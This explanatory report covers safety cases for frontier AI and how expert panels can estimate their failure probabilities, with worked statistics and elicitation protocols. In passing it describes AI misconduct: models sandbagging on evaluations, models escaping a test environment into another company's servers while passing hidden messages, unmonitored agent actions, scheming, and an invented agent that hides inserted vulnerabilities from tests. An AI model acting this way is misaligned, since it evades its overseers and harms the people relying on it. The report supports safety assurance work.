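# Expert elicitation of failure probabilities for AI developers' safety cases

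## Safety cases and why their reliability has to be judged

A safety case is a developer's structured argument, backed by evidence, that its system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Companies in nuclear power, aviation and other hazardous industries have written safety cases for decades, and developers of the most capable AI systems have recently begun to write them. A safety case can be wrong even when honest people wrote and checked it, so anyone who relies on safety cases needs some idea of how often they fail. The record for AI is too short to provide a failure rate, but expert elicitation can provide an estimate. Expert elicitation is a set procedure for obtaining probabilities, with their uncertainty, from people who know the subject.

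### What a safety case contains

The United Kingdom formally introduced the safety case for its nuclear industry in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). In energy, petrochemicals and transport, assurance had traditionally meant following set design rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the move away from this approach to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, after which critics objected that the rules did not push companies to assess their own systems comprehensively. A safety case makes the developer responsible for that assessment. The system is assumed to be unsafe, and the developer has to argue that it is safe.

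The top-level claim is the statement about safety that the whole safety case has to establish. It must describe an outcome, such as "the system does not pose unacceptable risk in this deployment". "We ran the best available tests" would not qualify, because it describes a process. The developer supports the top-level claim with sub-claims that together imply it, and attaches evidence to each sub-claim. The developer also has to state the scope, meaning the conditions under which the argument holds.

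Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for an AI assistant open to anyone with a free online account. The top-level claim is that the assistant does not pose unacceptable risk, defined as a probability of one in ten million or more, per year, of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The developer supports this by arguing that the assistant could not cause such harm even if it tried, because it does not cross the red line set for each dangerous capability on a list. The evidence includes an evaluation report, a report from outside red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) and a record of the expert consultation that fixed the red lines. The case allows for a year of expected improvement in prompting and in the software around the model. Once improvements have used up that allowance, the developer needs a new case. Buhl and colleagues offer the case as an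 illustration and do not claim that it would be sound.

Suppose the model recognised the evaluations as tests and deliberately underperformed. The evaluation report would still be accurate, but low scores would no longer support the sub-claim that the model stays below its red lines. A defeater is a specific reason, like this one, to doubt a claim or the step that supports it. Some writers include defeaters in the case itself. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) does this in its worked example, a case for the coding agent of a fictional firm, RobotCorp. The case has entries for defeaters and for warrants, which state what a step in the argument depends on. It also makes a weaker claim than the assistant's case. RobotCorp's managers are deciding whether to fund further work, so the case need only show that an argument for deployment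 could succeed once the firm has built the planned controls and gathered the evidence.

The developer usually writes the safety case. A reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and a decision-maker, such as the board or a regulator, uses it to permit or refuse the next step. A regulator may act as both reviewer and decision-maker. A false acceptance occurs when the decision-maker accepts a case whose top-level claim is false. This can happen even after review. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which the safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a conclusion the company had already reached.

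### Developers' practice in late 2026

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, posted on September 28, 2026, proposed that no developer should continue a frontier reinforcement learning run without structured safety documentation. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards successful attempts.) Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star", said it was still working on a framework, and doubted that anyone could yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

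The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the measures. Developers would review training data both by hand and with AI agents, attack their own sandboxes (the closed environments in which models run) to find gaps, keep uneditable transcripts of what agents did, and run live monitoring that can pause a training run automatically. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who outlined the guidelines in his newsletter thezvi, adds that OpenAI wants staff to dissent through pre-mortems, in which they imagine that the run has gone wrong and ask why. It also wants approval from the research lead, the Head of Safety and the Chief Scientist. All three work for the company that wants the run to go ahead. Mowshowitz welcomed the list but did not think that doing everything on it would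 amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

By November 18, OpenAI listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and the company requires a safety review before a model advances to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies heavily on sandboxes and monitoring because it cannot yet count on the model's alignment, its disposition to act as its developers intend. Employees then use the model for practical work. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of the post, they can give it wider access to the internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, so safety depends more on alignment and live monitoring. A model that is safe enough for one stage may therefore not be safe enough for the next.

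OpenAI says that its Safety Advisory Group may review these determinations and that a committee of the board may oversee them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, the group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and the board's committee provides oversight. These roles may change, since OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

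Outside reviewers have a foothold as well. On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations whose assessments, in its words, are "complementing our safety cases". Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the four claims that one of them, Apollo Research, will assess:

- training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers' intentions;
- strong evaluations and red-teaming do not bring out subversion;
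- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable.

These four claims have the form of sub-claims in a safety case, and any one could be false while the others are true. Apollo will judge them with restricted access. WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objected that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to more employees and that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet.

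Feakins and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also included safety cases in their safety frameworks, but they think AI safety cases use the name without enough of the method. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that the tests before release are one step among many. Most AI safety cases have instead rested on a developer not finding problems at deployment. OpenAI's attention to training partly addresses this criticism. But Feakins and colleagues also object to splitting the case into components, because a decision in training affects everything afterwards, and this objection applies to writing separate guidelines for a single phase of training.

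The demands on safety cases are growing. On November 30, OpenAI proposed that developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems (Anews, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). The value of such a demonstration depends largely on how likely it is to be correct.

### Why the failure rate cannot be counted

The obvious way to find that chance is to count the false acceptances among accepted safety cases. Suppose a regulator wanted to show from this record alone that the failure rate is below 1%. If each accepted case fails independently with probability p, the chance of n cases in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. With p at 1%, this chance first drops below 5% at n = 299 (0.99^299 ≈ 0.0495). So 299 cases without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. Here, 95% confidence means that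 a process with a failure rate of 1% or more would produce a run that long without a failure at most 5% of the time.

Even a good process would usually fail this test. A process with a true failure rate of 0.5% would get through 299 cases without a failure only about 22% of the time, and if one failure occurred, the regulator would need 473 cases in total to reach the same bound. Short records establish very little. Ten cases without a failure, for example, only bound the failure rate below 26%.

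AI developers have had little time to build a record. OpenAI was still calling safety cases a new process in November 2026. If ten developers each completed a case every month, they would need two and a half years to reach 299, and by then the later cases would concern very different systems from the earlier ones. One reason OpenAI gives for doubting that AI safety cases can match those in aviation is that new complexity emerges at each level of capability. A clean record with weaker models is poor evidence about a stronger one. A case for continuing a training run also has a different top-level claim from a case for releasing a product to the public, so the two may not belong in the same count.

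The cases also would not be independent. One developer's successive safety cases would probably rely on the same monitoring software, the same evaluation methods and often the same reviewers, so one flaw in the monitor could make a whole series of them false at once. At the extreme, 299 cases that share one decisive assumption provide little more information about it than a single case.

Even with a perfect archive, the regulator would still have to recognise failures. In July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's later technical report, which Tom's Hardware describes in *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*, found that the models responsible had been leaving each other messages since May. Someone counting failures in June would not have counted these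 hidden messages as one. In October the evaluators METR and Redwood Research disclosed several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal system, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Neither episode counts as a known false acceptance, because both the break-in and the evaluators' review came before OpenAI published its guidelines.

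For some top-level claims, waiting would not help either. Take the ceiling in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, one chance in ten million per year. If the true risk were one in ten thousand, a thousand times too high, the claim would be false, and the system would still have a 99.9% chance of running for ten years without the catastrophe. (What exactly should count as a failure therefore needs a careful definition.)

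Older industries have written many more safety cases than AI developers have, but their experience does not provide a failure rate that could be applied to AI. Buhl and colleagues report little empirical evidence that safety cases work, and add that the nature of risk makes such evidence hard to produce. Practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but that is also an expert judgement.

### A probability and the uncertainty about it

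Experts can use information that a tally of failures leaves out, such as red-teaming results, near misses, faults in similar monitors elsewhere and the details of the safety case's argument. Managers who approve a safety case already make this kind of judgement, usually without stating a probability. Expert elicitation requires them, or people better placed to judge, to give a probability and say how unsure they are of it.

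A serious objection to elicitation is that failures too rare or too well hidden to count can't be used to test the experts' calibration, the agreement between their stated probabilities and how often the events occur. An elicited figure could then become paper safety, assurance that exists only in the documents. The objection is strongest when an expert gives a single number with no range. An expert who also reports a wide range of uncertainty has at least disclosed how little evidence supports the number, although experts can misjudge their own uncertainty too.

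The chance that an event occurs is different from uncertainty about that chance. Suppose two experts, Anna and Ben, estimate how often a developer's accepted safety cases fail. Anna is sure that the rate is 5%. Ben thinks there is a 90% chance that the developer's method is sound and the rate is zero, and a 10% chance that the method has a deep flaw and half of the cases fail. Both would give the next case a 5% chance of failing, since Ben's 10% chance of a 50% failure rate also works out to 5%.

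Their other estimates differ. Anna puts the chance that the next two cases both fail at 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. Ben puts it at 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2.5%, ten times as high, because a flaw in the method would affect both. If the next case fails, Anna will still expect a failure rate of 5%, while Ben will know that the method has the flaw and expect 50%. If a regulator capped the failure rate at 10%, Anna would be certain that the developer meets the cap, while Ben would see a 10% chance that it does not. A panel that recorded only "5%" from each of them would miss these differences. Risk analysts call Ben's kind of doubt epistemic uncertainty, and more evidence about the method could reduce it.

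To estimate the failure probability of a whole safety case, an analyst first divides the ways it could fail into a sequence of stages. For each stage, each expert gives a probability of failure, conditional on what happened at the earlier stages, and a range around it. The analyst then fits a beta distribution, a two-parameter distribution on the range from 0 to 1, to represent that expert's uncertainty. Pooling combines the experts' distributions into one for each stage. Propagation then computes the uncertainty of the total from the uncertainties of the stages, often by Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws random values from the stages' distributions and calculates the total each time. No panel of human experts appears to have published such per-stage estimates for a real developer's safety case. In the closest studies, experts answered questions about the risk of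 AI misuse, doubts over safety-case claims, or models of how people might lose control of AI.

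## What counts as failure, and the stages at which it occurs

A panel cannot estimate how often safety cases fail until its members agree on what a failure is. An expert may use "failure" to mean that the case's argument was unsound, its top-level claim was false, a decision-maker accepted a false claim, or the system went on to do harm. These events have different probabilities. If one expert estimates the chance of an unsound argument and another estimates the chance of harm, the average of their answers is not a meaningful estimate of either.

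### Unsound arguments, false claims, false acceptances and harm

A flaw in a safety case's argument removes a reason to believe the top-level claim but doesn't show that the claim is false. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* defines a sound argument as a valid one in which every step is justified well enough to accept as true. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) gives examples of unsound arguments about small drones. One is that a drone is safe because its last 100 flights went without trouble. Another is that a drone can receive a signal in the air because it can receive one on the ground. Neither conclusion follows, but either could be true.

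A top-level claim that states a probability can be false for years without any harm, and an accident can happen even when the claim is true. For example, if a developer claims that the risk of an accident is below 1 in 10,000 and it is really 1 in 20,000, the claim is true even if the system has an accident in the first week.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) separates the probability of safety stated in a claim from the confidence that the supporting argument deserves. Both affect how strongly anyone should believe that a deployed system will be safe. Suppose a developer puts the risk at 1 in 10,000. A reader is 95% confident in the argument, and would put the risk at 1 in 100 if the argument is wrong. The reader's overall risk is 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about 1 in 1,700. More than four-fifths of it comes from the 5% chance that the argument is wrong, which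 the developer's figure leaves out. A developer can also make a weaker claim, stating a higher risk, that readers can be more confident in.

A false acceptance requires both a false claim and a decision to accept the case. If a reviewer finds that the claim is false and the decision-maker refuses the case, the process has worked. Harm can also occur without an acceptance. For example, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers, which did not require anyone to approve a release.

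People sometimes use "failure" for a fifth event, in which the developer never produces an adequate safety case. Suppose a forecaster gives a company less than a 20% chance of producing a convincing case for a very powerful system within four years. The implied chance of failure, more than 80%, is not the chance that an accepted case is false or that the system does harm. The company might hold the system back or deploy it without a case. The system might also be safe even though nobody can show it. For example, someone could think a model is 80% likely not to be scheming (covertly pursuing aims that its developers do not share) and still have no test that would settle the question.

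### Accepting unsafe systems

The phrase "the chance of a false acceptance" is ambiguous even when everyone agrees on the event. In an invented set of 100 systems, each with a safety case, 20 are unsafe, meaning that the top-level claim of their safety case is false. Reviewers reject 70% of the unsafe systems and mistakenly reject 10% of the safe ones.

| | Safe | Unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
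| Accepted | 72 | 6 | 78 |
| Rejected | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Review accepts 6 of the 20 unsafe systems, so the chance that it accepts an unsafe system is 30%. Of the 78 systems it accepts, 6 are unsafe, so the chance that an accepted system is unsafe is 7.7%. An auditor assessing the reviewers needs the 30% figure, while a member of the public deciding whether to trust an approved system needs the 7.7% figure. An expert asked only for "the false acceptance rate" could reasonably give either.

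*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) gives the general formula. Let π be the share of proposed conclusions that are correct, v the chance that a checker accepts a correct one, and f the chance that it accepts an incorrect one. The chance that an accepted conclusion is correct is then

πv / (πv + (1 − π)f).

For the 100 systems, π is 0.8, v is 0.9 and f is 0.3, so 0.72 / 0.78, or 92.3%, of the accepted systems are safe. The other 7.7% are unsafe.

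The result depends heavily on π. If 50 of the 100 systems were unsafe, the same reviewers would accept 15 unsafe systems and 45 safe ones, so a quarter of the accepted systems would be unsafe. If only two were unsafe, the share would be about 0.7%. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* gives a more extreme example, in which a checker accepts 90% of correct conclusions and only 1% of incorrect ones. If 1% of the conclusions it receives are correct, only 47.6% of those it accepts are correct.

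A regulator could estimate reviewers' error rates by planting known flaws in practice cases, if some of the flaws are as hard to find as real ones. This exercise would not show what share of real systems are unsafe. A panel asked how likely an accepted system is to be unsafe must therefore estimate that share too, or the analyst must get it from another source.

### Three ways to divide a failure into stages

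An analyst can follow the steps by which people make and review the safety case. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) describes the most basic one, the evidential step, in which a person judges that an item of evidence supports a claim. The evidence should raise the probability of the claim from P(c) to P(c | e). For an AI evaluation, an analyst could divide this step further and ask whether the test measures the right capability, whether the results are robust, and whether they carry over to deployment. The outside review and the decision follow. An analyst can use these stages to estimate the probability of false acceptance, but not to determine whether harm follows. The people who know most about each stage are easy to identify. Real cases don't always move through the stages in order, since a reviewer may send a case back several times.

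Alternatively, the analyst can list the barriers between a hazard and the harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) does this for AI misuse with a kill chain, an ordered list of what an attacker has to accomplish. To take over a company's network, the attacker has to study the target, get in, run malicious code, gain higher privileges, move to other machines, collect data, get the data out, and cause damage or extract money. Each phase has a probability of success given that all earlier phases succeeded. For a fairly skilled criminal group, the probabilities include 0.60 for getting in, 0.50 for running the code and 0.65 for moving to other machines. Multiplying all eight probabilities gives a 0.084 chance of completing the attack.

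Anterola and colleagues present these figures as illustrations of the method, and their own check shows how far off such a chain can be. In a simulated network attack, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole sequence in six of ten attempts, which gives a probability of about 0.60, seven times the chain's figure for what is meant to be the same quantity. One likely cause is that they borrowed the phase probabilities from a model of ransomware attacks on smaller firms, where different phases are hard. But varying the probabilities of the two phases that were hardest in the simulation moves the chain's result only between about 0.05 and 0.12, so those two phases cannot explain the gap. Experts could estimate every stage carefully and still produce a poor total if the stages describe a different event from the one that matters.

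The analyst can also divide failure by period in the model's life. Feakins and colleagues describe the safety case as a document that engineers maintain from the start of development until they retire the system. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* likewise provides for risk assessment during development and after deployment. This division matches the decisions a developer makes. However, the periods are not barriers, because a model can do harm in any of them, and a longer life adds chances for harm.

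A developer's work in one period can also change the estimate for the next. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that pre-deployment evaluations had not captured, and OpenAI paused access. It then built new evaluations, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and restored limited access. Internal use exposed the company to the model's failures but also tested the model before wider use. An expert asked about external release would need to know whether a period of internal use had come first.

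### Claims that must all hold and barriers that must all fail

The same probability of failure at one stage can be alarming or reassuring, depending on how the stages combine. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) needs two claims about an AI agent to hold. The first is that the agent gives wrong answers in only a small fraction of cases, and the second is that its setting is so low-stakes that errors at this rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome. If either claim is false, the argument fails. With a series of barriers, by contrast, harm occurs only if all of them fail.

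Suppose a safety case requires two independent claims, each with a 5% chance of being false. The chance that at least one is false is 9.75%, and it rises with every claim added. If the developer instead has two independent barriers, either of which can stop the harm alone, and each has a 5% chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 0.25%. That is 39 times smaller, and another barrier would reduce it further. An analyst who mistakes required claims for barriers will therefore make a weak safety case look much stronger than it is.

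A single stage may also contain alternatives. In the cyber model of Anterola and colleagues, an attacker can get in through a deceptive email or through a software vulnerability, and either is enough. If the email works with probability 0.4 and the vulnerability, independently, with probability 0.3, the attacker gets in with probability 1 − 0.6 × 0.7, or 0.58. An expert who thinks only about email will underestimate the attacker's chances.

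It is rarely safe to assume that the stages of a safety case fail independently, so experts have to be asked about each stage conditional on what happened earlier. In an invented population of 1,000 models that all have a dangerous property, 800 show it openly and 200 conceal it. The developer's tests miss 5% of the open models and 80% of the concealing ones, which makes 40 + 160 = 200 misses. An outside reviewer would accept 10% of the open models and 90% of the concealing ones, whatever the tests found. The reviewer would therefore accept 260 of the 1,000 models, or 26%, but 4 + 144 = 148 of the 200 that the tests missed, or 74%.

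The reviewer's skill is the same in both calculations. The models are different, because the ones that got past the tests are mostly the ones that are good at concealment. An expert who gives 26% for the review stage has answered a different question, and the total would come out almost three times too low. Anterola and colleagues give a similar reason for conditioning on earlier stages in their model of biological attacks: a team skilled enough to get through one difficult laboratory stage is more likely to get through the next. (How to word such questions so that experts keep the condition in mind is a matter for the elicitation itself.)

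### RobotCorp's limit of 1 in 10,000

RobotCorp, a fictional firm, makes robots that share a workspace with people and wants a coding agent to write some of the robots' software. The top-level claim in its safety case is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty.

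This claim is far more precise than "the system is safe", but an expert who hears "over the next three months" could easily leave out harm that occurs later. The three months cover only the agent's work, and harm counts over the whole lifetime of the products that contain its code. If the agent writes a flawed line this month and a robot injures two workers because of it three years from now, that is unacceptable harm under the claim.

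*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* divides the permitted risk of 1 in 10,000 among three causes of harm: 1 in 20,000 for human malice, 1 in 40,000 for the agent's mistakes, and 1 in 40,000 for its scheming. These shares can be added only if each way of causing harm counts under exactly one cause. Harm with several causes is assigned to the dominant one, but nobody has yet tested this rule on mixed cases, such as a malicious employee who exploits a scheming agent. The safety case leaves malice and mistakes to separate safety cases that the team did not write, so three-quarters of the permitted risk depends on those. The limit for scheming through the robots' code is 1 in 40,000, which uses the whole scheming share and leaves none for other kinds of scheming, such as diverting money. The team acknowledges that it has not yet divided the scheming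 share.

The case contains both barriers and required claims. Code review should catch a harmful change before it enters the product, and if it doesn't, physical limits on the robot should still prevent an injury. An injury through the code therefore requires both barriers to fail. But code review counts as adequate only if four claims all hold: it covers every change, its checks are independent, it examines changes in combination, and it leads to a quick response. If the agent helped to write the checking tools, they could all have the same blind spot, and several tools would then catch no more than one would. Physical limits on the robot also would not stop the agent from causing a loss of more than $10 million through the firm's finance systems.

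The team lists as an open defeater that the figure of 1 in 10,000 has no derivation and the case has no assessment of confidence. Only after it could not make an adequate case for deployment as first proposed did the team add controls to the system and turn to a funding decision. If RobotCorp's managers now accept a false claim, the immediate cost is wasted money. A panel estimating the chance of this error would not be estimating the chance that RobotCorp deploys an unsafe agent.

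### The external review of Google DeepMind's case

RobotCorp's team had first hoped to reuse a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, published in 2025, in which Google DeepMind argued that the model was unable to cause severe harm by scheming. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) reports the findings of six reviewers who each spent about one day a week for three months reviewing that safety case. Stephen Barrett and Robin Bloomfield worked on both the review and the RobotCorp case, so the two are not independent views of what a safety case should contain.

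The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing a clear argument but found the top-level claim under-specified. DeepMind did not define severe harm in the case or make clear whether "internal deployment" meant use within Google DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The abstract describes the model as "almost certainly incapable" of severe harm, while the diagram of the argument uses an unqualified "could not". An expert could consistently judge the first claim true and the second false.

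Barrett and colleagues set their threshold for severe harm at more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. DeepMind had argued that a model needs both situational awareness and stealth at the level of the best humans to do severe harm, so a model lacking either would be safe. Barrett and colleagues objected that people have done great damage without any stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million. Only the CrowdStrike incident meets their own threshold for severe harm, though both would far exceed RobotCorp's limit of $10 million.

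DeepMind had itself named several defeaters and still expected the case to hold for the near future, but it did not say how much risk those defeaters left or why that risk was acceptable. The reviewers judged that DeepMind's tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model performs poorly on the tested tasks, and only weak support to the claim that it lacks the same abilities in deployment. They reported these judgements in words rather than numbers because numerical likelihoods would have been highly subjective and the items of evidence overlapped. Both objections also apply to expert elicitation. Experts can express the subjectivity by giving a range around each estimate, but overlapping evidence is harder to deal with. Experts who treat related tests as separate confirmations will be too confident, however wide a range they are allowed to give.

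The review gives good reasons to think that DeepMind's argument was unsound, but it does not establish that the model was unsafe. The reviewers also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment. Counting the case as a false acceptance would therefore mean assuming both that its claim was false and that DeepMind decided to accept it.

### An invented example with three stages

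The calculations in the rest of this report use the following invented example. A developer wants to release a coding agent to business customers for one year. The dangerous property is a tendency to insert hidden vulnerabilities into customers' software. Harm occurs if at least one such vulnerability costs a customer more than $10 million within the year. The developer's top-level claim is that the chance of harm is below 1 in 1,000.

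| Stage | What happens | What the expert takes as given |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | The developer's tests miss the property | The agent has the property |
| Review | The outside reviewer accepts the case | The agent has the property, and the tests missed it |
| Use | Safeguards in use do not stop the harm | The agent has the property, the tests missed it, and the reviewer accepted the case |

For simplicity, the reviewer in this invented example also makes the release decision. If the tests find the property or the reviewer rejects the case, the developer does not release the agent. The example excludes any harm during development. The safeguards include monitoring of the agent and the customers' own code checks. If the agent has the property but never has occasion to act on it, no harm occurs, even though the safeguards did nothing. Experts should therefore judge the last stage by whether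 harm occurs during the year.

The example also assumes that the safeguards would let harm through more than once in 1,000 uses if an agent with this property were in use. The top-level claim is then false whenever the agent has the property, so an acceptance at the review stage is a false acceptance. Multiplying the three probabilities gives the chance of harm for an agent that has the property. The chance of harm for an agent that may or may not have the property also depends on how likely the agent is to have it, which none of the three questions covers.

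## How a small panel is asked for probabilities

For the invented coding agent, a panel must estimate three conditional probabilities: that the tests miss the dangerous property, that the reviewer then accepts the case, and that the safeguards then fail to stop the harm. A facilitator, who needs to know more about elicitation than about coding agents, runs the session. The experts study the evidence, answer privately, explain their answers to each other and usually answer again. Most published protocols (set procedures for such a session) roughly follow these steps, but they differ on when experts should see the evidence, how freely they should talk and whether they have to agree.

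### Choosing and briefing the experts

Suppose the facilitator invites five people. Ada designs evaluations, Bram reviews safety cases, Chen studies how models conceal their behaviour, Dora runs monitoring systems and Emil looks for software vulnerabilities. None of them knows all three stages well. Anterola and colleagues recommend a similar mix of experts for estimating how much AI would help a biological attacker. They want biosecurity experts who can relate benchmark scores to the real world, weapons experts who can judge whether a scenario is realistic, and people who work in biodefence.

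Hemming, Burgman and colleagues report in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* that age, experience, publications and peer recommendations are poor predictors of how well an expert will estimate. Past performance on closely related tasks is the best predictor, but organisers rarely have a record of it, so Hemming and colleagues advise inviting a varied group of people who can understand the questions. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2019), a statistician's account of the Sheffield protocol, warns against putting an expert on a panel with someone they would naturally defer to. If one panel member reports to another, the facilitator should replace one of them.

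Before the session, the facilitator sends everyone a briefing pack with the definitions of the property and the harm, the test reports, the reviewer's instructions, and the monitoring system's record of catches and misses. The experts can add evidence that the facilitator has overlooked. The pack counters the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge an event more probable when examples are easy to recall. If Emil spent last month cleaning up after a hidden vulnerability, he will remember it more vividly than years of uneventful code reviews.

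Hemming and colleagues would send background data only after the first answers, because experts may anchor on it, meaning they start from a number already in mind and adjust too little. But an expert can hardly judge a safety case without reading the evidence, so this panel has to read the pack first. The facilitator can still remove the developer's own estimates of how likely each stage is to fail. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* similarly suggests that reviewers may wish to judge the remaining risk themselves before they read the developer's assessment.

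The experts also need practice in expressing uncertainty. When the European Food Safety Authority first tried an elicitation by email, it sent detailed written instructions, but the answers showed that the experts had either not read them or not fully understood them. Hemming and colleagues suggest practice questions about the weather, traffic or share prices, whose answers are known within days. Anterola and colleagues consider such training especially important for biological risks, because experts must reason about attacks that have never happened.

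Someone can be good at estimating probabilities and still misunderstand the safety case. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* proposes testing whether decision-makers can explain a case, reason with it, use it to make predictions, challenge it and revise it. A facilitator could test a panel in the same five ways, although the team that devised the tests has not yet taken them itself.

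### A bad question and a better one

For the review stage, a facilitator might be tempted to ask:

> How likely is the reviewer to wrongly approve the agent?

This is as ambiguous as "the false acceptance rate", and an expert could also take it to mean the chance that this particular agent is both dangerous and approved. Nothing in the wording reminds the panel that the tests have already missed the property. A better version is:

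> Suppose a very large number of coding agents like the one in the briefing pack are submitted for a one-year release to business customers. All of them tend to insert hidden vulnerabilities into customers' software, and the developer's tests have missed this in every one. For how many out of every 100 would the outside reviewer accept the safety case?

Hemming and colleagues recommend asking for frequencies wherever possible, because experts are less likely to misread them. The phrase "over a very large number" also matters, because if the true rate is 40% and the experts imagine exactly 100 agents, chance alone will typically move the count by about five in either direction. The experts would then add this variation to their uncertainty about the rate, making their ranges too wide.

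An expert can forget the condition soon after reading it, so the facilitator can ask each expert to write down a few ways a dangerous agent could have got past the tests, and then to say what the reviewer would see in each case. An expert who has just written "the agent recognised the tests" will probably consider whether the same agent could also fool the reviewer.

SaferAI, a research organisation, has put conditional questions of this kind to nine cybersecurity experts. It set out its approach in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) and applied it in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). It asked the experts how likely a given attacker, helped by a language model that could solve benchmark tasks up to a stated difficulty, would be to complete a given step against a given target. The questions were precise, but some experts objected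 that the benchmark task had little to do with the step. SaferAI's researchers conceded this for some steps, judging neither of their two benchmarks ideal for an attacker's movement between machines or for ransom negotiations. In the safety-case example, a test score would have the same weakness if it came from tasks unlike the work customers will give the agent.

### Medians, ranges and stated confidence

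For each stage, the facilitator needs a range as well as a single number. In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), experts start with a plausible range, wide enough that a value outside it would greatly surprise them. They then give a median, which they think is equally likely to be too high or too low, and quartiles, which split each half into two equally likely parts. Suppose Ada's plausible range for the review question runs from 10% to 80%, her median is 30% and her quartiles are 22% and 40%. She should be equally willing to bet that the true rate is below 22%, between 22% and 30%, between 30% and 40%, or above 40%.

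The facilitator tests Ada's range by asking her to imagine a report that the true figure is 85%. The range can stand if she would assume the report was mistaken, but it is too narrow if she would find the figure believable.

Asking for the range first helps reduce overconfidence. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* describes some studies in which as few as 65% of the intervals that people had called 95% certain contained the true value. This may be because people often give a best estimate first and then don't move far enough from it. When the range comes first, its two ends pull the median in opposite directions, so their effects should roughly cancel.

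People also find 95% hard to distinguish from "almost sure". In one experiment, people on a training course estimated how long a taxi would take to reach Heathrow Airport. Some first gave a time they were 95% confident of beating, and others first gave one they were almost sure of beating. Both groups answered about 90 minutes on average. The sample was small, but the result is a reason to fit distributions to medians and quartiles, as SHELF's developers recommend, and to use extreme values mainly to get the expert to consider a wider range of values.

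In the IDEA protocol, whose name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate, an expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess. The expert then states how confident they are, usually between 50% and 100%, that the truth lies in the range. The analyst rescales everyone's range to the same confidence. If B is the best guess, L and U are the lower and upper values, C is the stated confidence and S is the standard confidence, the new limits are

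B − (B − L) × S/C and B + (U − B) × S/C.

Suppose Dora gives a range of 20% to 50%, with a best guess of 35% and 60% confidence in the range. Rescaled to 80% confidence, her range becomes 15% to 55%. Hemming and colleagues report that people were less overconfident when they had to state their own confidence, even though the analyst rescaled the ranges afterwards. The straight-line formula is crude and can produce limits below 0 or above 100%, which the analyst then has to cut off. The best guess has no fixed meaning in IDEA, so an expert may mean the median, the mean or the single most likely value, and these can differ widely for a rare failure. Anyone who plans to fit a distribution should ask for the median by name.

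In another SHELF format, roulette, experts place counters in bins to show where the true value probably lies. Most people find it easy, but they tend to spread the counters too evenly, so the choice of bins affects the answer. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* describes an exercise in which course participants estimated how many medals China would win at the next Summer Olympics. Those with a single bin for "less than 60" gave it an average probability of 0.077, while those with two bins covering the same range gave them an average total of 0.104.

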